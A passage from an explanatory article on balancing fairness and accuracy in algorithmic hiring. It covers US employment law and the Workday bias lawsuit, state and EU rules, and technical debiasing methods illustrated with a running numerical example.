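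Cofone argues that this approach eases the conflict between the two kinds of discrimination. The finished model does not use race as an input, and nobody alters an applicant's score. The wording of the 1991 ban fits this approach poorly because it concerns test results, not the records of past employees. But the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral step intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. A judge who agreed would probably object to rewriting labels for that purpose, but might be more sympathetic to an employer that re-examined everyone's ratings and corrected the wrong ones.

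### Which ways of reducing a disparity remain open?

The risk depends mostly on where the process uses group membership. The ratings below are based on a rough reading of the statute and *Ricci*, because courts have decided few cases about fairness methods in hiring models.

| What the employer does | Where group membership comes in | Risk under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a separate threshold for each group | In each applicant's result | High |
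| Changes the model after seeing applicants' results by race | As the reason for the change | High |
| Rewrites old labels for one group | In the training data | Unclear |
| Adds a fairness constraint during training only | In the training procedure | Unclear |
| Compares equally accurate models before using any of them | In the comparison | Lower |
| Adds a better test, or corrects ratings, for everyone | Only in measuring the results | Low |

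Employers can also recruit more widely, choose a target variable that better reflects the job, or change working conditions that drive some people out. None of these steps requires judging an applicant by their group.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion is hard to follow on comparing models, the most useful of the middle cases. The opinion treats race-neutral changes as discrimination when they are meant to alter the racial balance. But it also accepts that an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. It would make little sense to also hold the employer liable for adopting that practice. The sensible reading is that an employer may prefer the model with the smaller gap when it gives up nothing, especially before it has scored any applicants. Bloomberg Government reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to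 keep testing for disparities.

An employer that stops testing takes a different risk, because it won't know which of its models has the smaller gap, and an applicant's expert may find that out in court.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American case on these questions is Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against the software company Workday. Mobley claimed that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is black, over 40 and disabled, according to WFTV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software.

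Lin's later rulings have mostly allowed the case to continue. In May 2025 she preliminarily certified a collective action for the age claims, which allowed other applicants to join. Hill (2026) reported in *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* on 1 July 2026 that the judge had rejected a motion by Workday to dismiss the suit. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* describes a ruling that claims under California law could go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates.

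More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break it up and to refuse to certify nationwide classes for claims about race, sex, age and disability (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). If the court breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). The hearing on both motions is due on 9 March 2027.

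Much of Workday's argument concerns the first of the three steps, in which the plaintiffs must show that a particular practice caused the harm. The plaintiffs challenge three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built the features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It says there is no evidence that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened the great majority of the 15,000. It also says that the employers' recruiters decided whom to reject.

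According to Workday, the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This similarity is weaker evidence against disparate impact than it sounds, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Suppose both groups of employers interviewed 10% of younger applicants, but those without the feature interviewed 8% of older applicants and those with it interviewed 4%. Most older applicants would report rejection or silence from both groups, even though the ratio of older to younger applicants' selection rates would be 0.8 without the feature and 0.4 with it.

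Nobody has made that comparison for age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the two sides exchanged does not include applicants' ages. An employer or vendor that never records a protected trait can't easily check for a disparity, and applicants can't easily prove one.

The age claims fall under a different statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which gives employers an easier defence because they can point to any reasonable factor other than age. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left that statute out of its opinion, so the opinion doesn't settle even the government's view of the age claims, which are the largest part of this case.

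### State and city rules

States have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government, but most regulate how employers use these tools, and few specify how large a disparity is acceptable.

Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on 1 October 2026. Mills says it explicitly bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, and calls it the strictest such rule in any state. An employer can't answer a claim by saying that the software made the decision. The rule matters in disputes like Workday's, where the vendor blames the employers and an employer might blame the vendor. The law wouldn't by itself make an accurate, job-related model unlawful.

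California's civil rights regulations have covered automated hiring systems since October 2025. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years. A court can consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, how good the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test, though the federal opinion has made some hesitate.

An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. It specifically bans using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, though that rule covers only the most obvious proxy. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in hiring.

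Colorado's legislature passed a broader law in 2024 requiring developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In 2025 it postponed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026 to allow time to rewrite it. In December 2025, a federal executive order against state AI laws singled out Colorado's, claiming that it might force models to produce false results to avoid a disparate impact. That claim depends on the recorded outcomes being unbiased.

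New York City's Local Law 144 relies on public disclosure. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the selection rates by sex and race, along with the ratio of each group's rate to the highest group's. The employer in the running example would publish a ratio of 0.67 and could keep using the model, because the law sets no minimum ratio. The law doesn't require figures for age or disability.

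Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills, but enforcement has been weak. The state comptroller's auditors reported in December 2025 that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The rule depends on employers publishing unflattering numbers, and it is unlikely to work if few of them expect anyone to check.

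### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

The EU equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. A neutral practice is unlawful if it puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer has a legitimate aim and its means are "appropriate and necessary". Directives apply this test to race, sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. EU law has no four-fifths rule, so national courts judge the size of the disadvantage case by case.

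European employers have a heavier burden than those in the United States. Once applicants have established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must show that it could not reasonably have achieved its aim with a less harmful method, whereas under Title VII the applicant must identify such a method. Proof that a model predicts performance would therefore help a European employer show that the model is appropriate, but might not show that it is necessary. If a work-sample test would predict better and exclude fewer people from group B, the employer would need a good reason for not using it.

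Separate thresholds would be difficult to defend in Europe too. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed some preference for an under-represented sex when candidates are equally qualified, but it rejected automatic preference in *Kalanke* (1995). In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a rule that favored less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex. An employer that used sex as the reason to choose a candidate with a 0.4 chance of success over one with a 0.6 chance would be doing something similar.

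The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes systems for recruiting and selecting staff as high-risk. Their developers will have to examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

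The Act also deals with the missing data that has hampered the Workday plaintiffs. It lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must protect the information and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In the United States, the EEOC is proposing to drop the federal duty to keep records by race, sex and ethnicity.

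## How can an employer or a regulator choose between fairness and accuracy?

Data can show an employer how much accuracy it would lose by narrowing a gap between groups, but not whether the loss is worth it. That depends on smaller decisions about what to predict, which mistakes matter and to whom, which definition of fairness to use, how large a gap to accept, and who should settle these questions.

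### What to predict, and which mistakes matter

Choosing the wrong outcome to predict can do damage that no later adjustment repairs. The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the example of a hospital programme that offers extra help to patients with complex needs. The hospital could select patients by predicting who will have high medical costs. But among patients with similar predicted costs, Black patients are considerably more likely than white patients to have at least five chronic conditions, probably because they have had worse access to care. Predicting health instead of cost would send more help to the sickest people. Predicting how much each patient would gain from the programme could be better still. An employer choosing staff for a training course has the same problem, because the people likely to perform best may not need the course.

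The employer then has to compare its mistakes. If a bad hire costs it C and missing a good one costs it M, the cheapest rule selects everyone whose chance of being good is at least

C / (C + M)

If a bad hire costs as much as a missed good one, the threshold is the usual 0.5. It is 0.75 if a bad hire costs three times as much, and 0.25 if a missed good hire costs three times as much. In the running example, the ratio of selection rates is 0.5 at the 0.75 threshold and 0.75 at the 0.25 threshold, although neither threshold takes fairness into account.

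These costs include only the employer's losses. Rejecting a qualified applicant may hurt someone who is unemployed far more than someone who already has a job, yet each rejection counts as one false negative. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) therefore calculates two totals, one for the decision-maker's benefit and one for how fairly the decisions treat the groups they affect.

### Which definition of fairness fits?

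The choice of fairness measure depends largely on whether the employer trusts its recorded outcomes. Equal opportunity is a poor guide if managers rated one group unfairly. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) explains that this kind of measurement error can be a reason to prefer demographic parity, which compares decisions without using recorded outcomes. Another reason is that everyone affected may want the same decision, as job applicants all want to be hired, whether or not they would be good at the job. An employer that trusts its ratings and thinks good applicants have the strongest claim to be hired has more reason to choose equal opportunity.

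Calibration is a useful check, but it doesn't rule out deliberate discrimination. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a hypothetical bank that wants to turn away black applicants, who mostly live in postcodes with high default rates. The bank could ignore income and credit history, score people by postcode alone and refuse nearly all its black applicants. Its scores would still be perfectly calibrated if black and white applicants within each postcode defaulted equally often.

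Barocas and colleagues think none of the statistical definitions of fairness is a suitable target to optimise, because a model can satisfy any of them and still be blatantly unfair. The definitions may work better as warnings that prompt someone to investigate why a gap exists. An employer that then decides to narrow the gap still needs a method.

### Three places to intervene

In *Survey on Fairness Notions and Related Tensions*, Alves, Bernier and colleagues group methods for balancing fairness and accuracy by whether they act before, during or after training, or at more than one of these stages.

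Before training, an employer can change how much each past employee counts. The reweighting method of Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders weights each person by the number of people who would share their group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the number who actually do. If the 200 people in the running example are past employees, each group would have 50 good employees if group and label were unrelated. Group A has 56, so each of them gets a weight of 50 ÷ 56 = 0.89. Group B has 44, so each of them gets 1.14. The weights for poor employees are reversed, 1.14 in A and 0.89 in B.

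Reweighting gives both groups a base rate of 50%. For a model that uses group membership, this has the same effect as moving the threshold to 0.56 for A and 0.44 for B. Nobody in the example has a chance between 0.44 and 0.56, so the employer still selects 60 from A and 40 from B. With finely graded scores the gap would narrow, but the employer couldn't choose by how much.

An employer can set a limit directly during training. Agarwal and colleagues (2018) do this with an algorithm called exponentiated gradient, which turns the limit into an adjustable penalty:

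1. Train the most accurate model and measure the gap.
2. If the gap exceeds the limit, raise the penalty and train again.
3. If a new model overshoots, so that the other group is now ahead, lower the penalty.
4. After many rounds, combine the models by picking one at random for each decision.

In the running example, a model with access to group membership doesn't change until the penalty reaches 0.1 points of accuracy for each point of the gap. Just above that, it drops A's 0.6 band and adds B's 0.4 band, so it selects 40 people from A and 60 from B. The penalty then falls, and the next model again selects 60 from A and 40 from B. Using each model half the time selects 50 from each group on average, with 70% accuracy. Whether someone in either band is selected depends on which model the algorithm happens to pick.

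The employer can adjust the thresholds after training, as Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed. Equal opportunity needs only one threshold per group. Equalized odds is harder because two rates have to match across groups, which usually requires some random selection. In the running example, the employer would select everyone in A's top band and a random 62% of A's 0.6 band, plus everyone in B's top two bands and a random 38% of B's 0.4 band. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of about 70% and a false positive rate of about 30%, and accuracy would be 70.5%.

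| Method | Needs the group of past employees? | Needs the group of each applicant? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Yes | No |
| Constrained training | Yes | No, but accuracy may suffer without it |
| Separate thresholds | Yes, to set the thresholds | Yes |

Separate thresholds work even on a model bought from a vendor, because the employer needs only the scores. But they are the riskiest of the three options under US employment law.

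### Changing the balance without retraining

An employer may want to change the balance between fairness and accuracy after it starts using a model. Sakata and Fukuchi give the example of a company whose regulator tightens its guidelines a few months after launch. Retraining a large model for every new limit could be too expensive. Adjusting thresholds takes little computation, but it can lose more accuracy than building the constraint into training. Their 2026 method is meant to avoid both problems by training the model once, in a way that prepares it for later threshold changes.

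Suppose an employer starts at exact demographic parity and gradually accepts a larger gap. Each step lets it reverse some of the decisions that parity forced, starting with people whose scores are closest to the parity thresholds. Reversing a decision about someone with probability p gains |2p − 1| correct decisions on average, so the gain is largest for people whose p is farthest from 0.5. Accuracy therefore recovers fastest if the people affected by these decisions have scores close to the parity thresholds. During training, the method transforms the features to move scores toward those thresholds while keeping the predictions accurate. After training, the user enters the largest acceptable gap, and a quick search finds the thresholds.

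In the experiments, one trained model covered ten settings. The method currently handles only two groups and yes-or-no outcomes, and it doesn't cover equalized odds. It also requires data on every applicant's group, which limits its use in hiring.

### Putting a price on a narrower gap

An employer still has to choose among the options these methods produce. With 100 posts, hiring 50 people from each group instead of 60 and 40 closes a gap of 20 percentage points but reduces good hires from 72 to 70. The change is worthwhile only if the employer values closing the gap at least as much as two good hires, or a tenth of a good hire per point. If a good hire is worth $50,000 more than a bad one, the change costs $100,000, or $5,000 per point. Keeping the 60–40 split is also a value judgment, because it treats closing the gap as worth less than $100,000.

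Narrowing the gap can be worth more at some points than at others. Suppose the employer cares only about the four-fifths rule, and failing it adds $60,000 to its expected legal costs. (This leaves aside for now the legal risk of selecting people by group.) Moving five jobs gives a split of 55 and 45, which passes. The employer loses one good hire, worth $50,000, but avoids the $60,000, so the move is worthwhile. Moving another five jobs would cost another $50,000 without reducing its expected legal costs any further.

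*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* uses a different kind of price. It adds a fixed bonus, λ, to the value of selecting anyone from a target group:

value = chance of success + λ (if the person is in the target group)

When the bonus λ is 0.2, someone from B with a 0.4 chance is worth as much to the employer as someone from A with a 0.6 chance. With any larger bonus (up to 0.4), the employer replaces all 20 people in A's 0.6 band with people from B and ends up with 40 hires from A and 60 from B. The employer goes past parity because the bonus for each extra person from B never shrinks. An employer therefore has to decide whether it wants more people from B or similar selection rates.

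### Who decides?

Fairness leaves the employer with two fewer good hires, but the applicants are the ones who get turned away, so letting the employer alone decide how much accuracy to give up favors the employer. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) first ask the people with a stake in the decisions which outcomes they prefer, then search for the policy that best fits the answers. *First-See-Then-Design* instead shows people the achievable trade-offs before they choose. That seems wise, since seeing how much accuracy exact parity loses might persuade its supporters to accept a small gap, or show its opponents that the loss is very small.

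Gathering these opinions is difficult. *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions* (2023) uses crowdsourcing because only a few people can attend a workshop. Participants' tasks include choosing between models after seeing performance figures. Other researchers have surveyed a diverse sample of Americans about how algorithms should balance competing goals when allocating government benefits. A survey can show what most people want, but a majority can outvote the group that a fairness rule is meant to protect.

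A regulator could avoid the debate by writing one definition of fairness into law. A 2019 Idaho bill that never passed would have required pretrial risk scores to have equal error rates across groups. Such a rule is easy to check, but the accuracy lost by following it varies greatly from one data set to another. A regulator could instead make employers report how many good hires they would lose, and how many jobs would go to different applicants, for several sizes of gap between groups.

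### Consequences or parity?

In the 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and coauthors argue that people should judge decisions by their consequences instead of by parity formulas. They prove that when a college wants a class that is both diverse and well prepared, following any of several common formulas almost always produces a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than another available policy would. They also test formulas on the hospital programme, using synthetic data that closely mirror real records of about 43,000 white and 5,600 Black patients. The programme has room for about 1,000 people. If it takes those most likely to have high costs, it enrols 758 patients who turn out to have high costs, and 205 of all those enrolled are Black. If it equalises false negative rates, it enrols 747 high-cost patients, and 113 of all those enrolled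 are Black.

The formula hurts Black patients because they are more likely to have high costs, so the unconstrained rule misses a smaller share of their high-cost cases. Equalising the miss rates means setting a higher threshold for them. Among women aged 25 to 34, the pattern reverses, and the same formula gets more Black patients into the programme. Even there, the authors see no reason to prefer the point where the rates match over other points on the Pareto frontier.

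*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) suggests that the two sides may understand fairness constraints differently. Some people think a constraint is a moral rule worth following whatever the results. Others think it is a rule of thumb for getting good results, and they should drop it when it doesn't produce them, as in the hospital example.

Defenders of parity can reply that people measure consequences with the same flawed data. An employer that says parity makes it lose two good hires is using its managers' ratings to decide who counts as a good hire. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, use consequences to criticise the usual definitions of fairness, but they admit that outcomes are uncertain, that people value them differently, and that it is hard to add up one person's gains and another's losses.

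The reply is good, but it supports only demographic parity, because equal opportunity relies on the same ratings. Demographic parity doesn't always correct for bad data. In the hospital example, costs understate Black patients' medical needs, yet demographic parity also cuts their places from 205 to 113. Doubts about the data are a reason to look for a better measure first. If there isn't one, demographic parity makes more sense when it would help the group whose outcomes the records probably understate.

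### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that many methods reach equality by making some people worse off without helping anyone. They call this levelling down. Their example is a lung cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients. Its developers can flag more Black patients as high risk until the number of false alarms becomes unacceptable. If a gap remains, they can close it by flagging fewer white patients. This last step equalizes the rates of missed cases, but it leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and helps no Black patients.

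This happens because developers usually try to keep as much accuracy as possible, and changing the uncertain decisions in both groups loses the least accuracy. That is why the most accurate way to achieve equal opportunity in the running example took places from group A and gave none to group B.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial code from two popular fairness toolkits. One example applied Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm to the Adult data, and the other applied reweighting to the German Credit data. Both narrowed the gap partly by lowering the advantaged group's results, a loss that may have been unnecessary, but the disadvantaged group gained. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite stronger evidence from computer vision that equalising can help nobody. Zietlow and colleagues found that most fairness methods there equalised true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

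Their remedy is a minimum rate constraint, which requires every group's rate to reach a set minimum. Treating the better-off group worse does not help a model meet this constraint. If the employer in the running example required a selection rate of at least 50% for each group, it would keep all 60 people from A and select 50 from B. The ratio would be 0.83 and accuracy 71%. On the Adult data, this approach raised women's rate of positive predictions to match men's without lowering men's. The approach usually reduces accuracy more than ordinary parity does for the same gap. Wilms and Heitz extend the theory of group thresholds to goals other than equality, and to partial as well as full enforcement.

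The objection is weak when the number of jobs is fixed, since every job that group A loses goes to someone from group B. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that one group may have to lose when a good is scarce. The objection is much stronger for medical screening, or for a cheap first test that an employer could offer to more people, though somebody still has to pay for the extra tests.

### Effects that take longer to appear

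The trade-offs so far cover a single round of decisions, but those decisions can change the applicants an employer or lender sees next. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) study this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, using a model in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. They show that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Suppose repayment adds 50 points and default subtracts 100. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds, so lending to many people below that level would hurt the disadvantaged group.

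Something similar could happen in hiring. If 60 of the 100 posts go to A and 40 to B, 73% of the hires from A and 70% of those from B turn out well. With an even split, the figures are 76% and 64%, so a manager who judged the groups by their track records would see a gap of 12 points instead of 3. But the number of successful employees from B would rise from 28 to 32, and some of them might train or recruit others.

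People may also respond to their chances of being hired before they apply. In the model from *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome* (2018), a group that expects rejection has less reason to acquire skills, so the employer's low expectations can come true. The paper proves that this inequality can persist under demographic parity.

Long-term effects can also count in favor of treating groups differently. The 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* accepts that a bank could have good reason to hold groups to different lending standards if doing so left wealth better spread over time. But an employer making a similar argument needs evidence about what happens to people after it hires them, which a test on old records can't provide.

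### Changing the workplace

An employer can also change the working conditions that its model treats as fixed. Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC that more training or a more family-friendly workplace could "undermine the seemingly prophetic nature of data mining's predictions". Barocas and colleagues similarly argue that courts could offer defendants transport and child care instead of predicting who will miss a hearing and punishing them for it.

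The employer in the earlier example wanted people who did good work and stayed for two years. Its model rejected everyone in the 0.6 band because only 18 of the 40 past employees in it had done both. Six good workers from group B in that band had left because of long commutes. If flexible hours had persuaded two of them to stay, 20 of the 40 would have succeeded and the model would have selected everyone in the band. The employer would then select 60 people from A and 40 from B, instead of 40 and 20, without using anyone's group membership.

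An employer that introduces flexible hours today will have to wait at least two years for records of who stayed under the new conditions. Until then, a model trained on the old records will keep predicting that people will leave. In the meantime, the employer could train the model to predict only whether people will do good work, which the long commutes had not affected.
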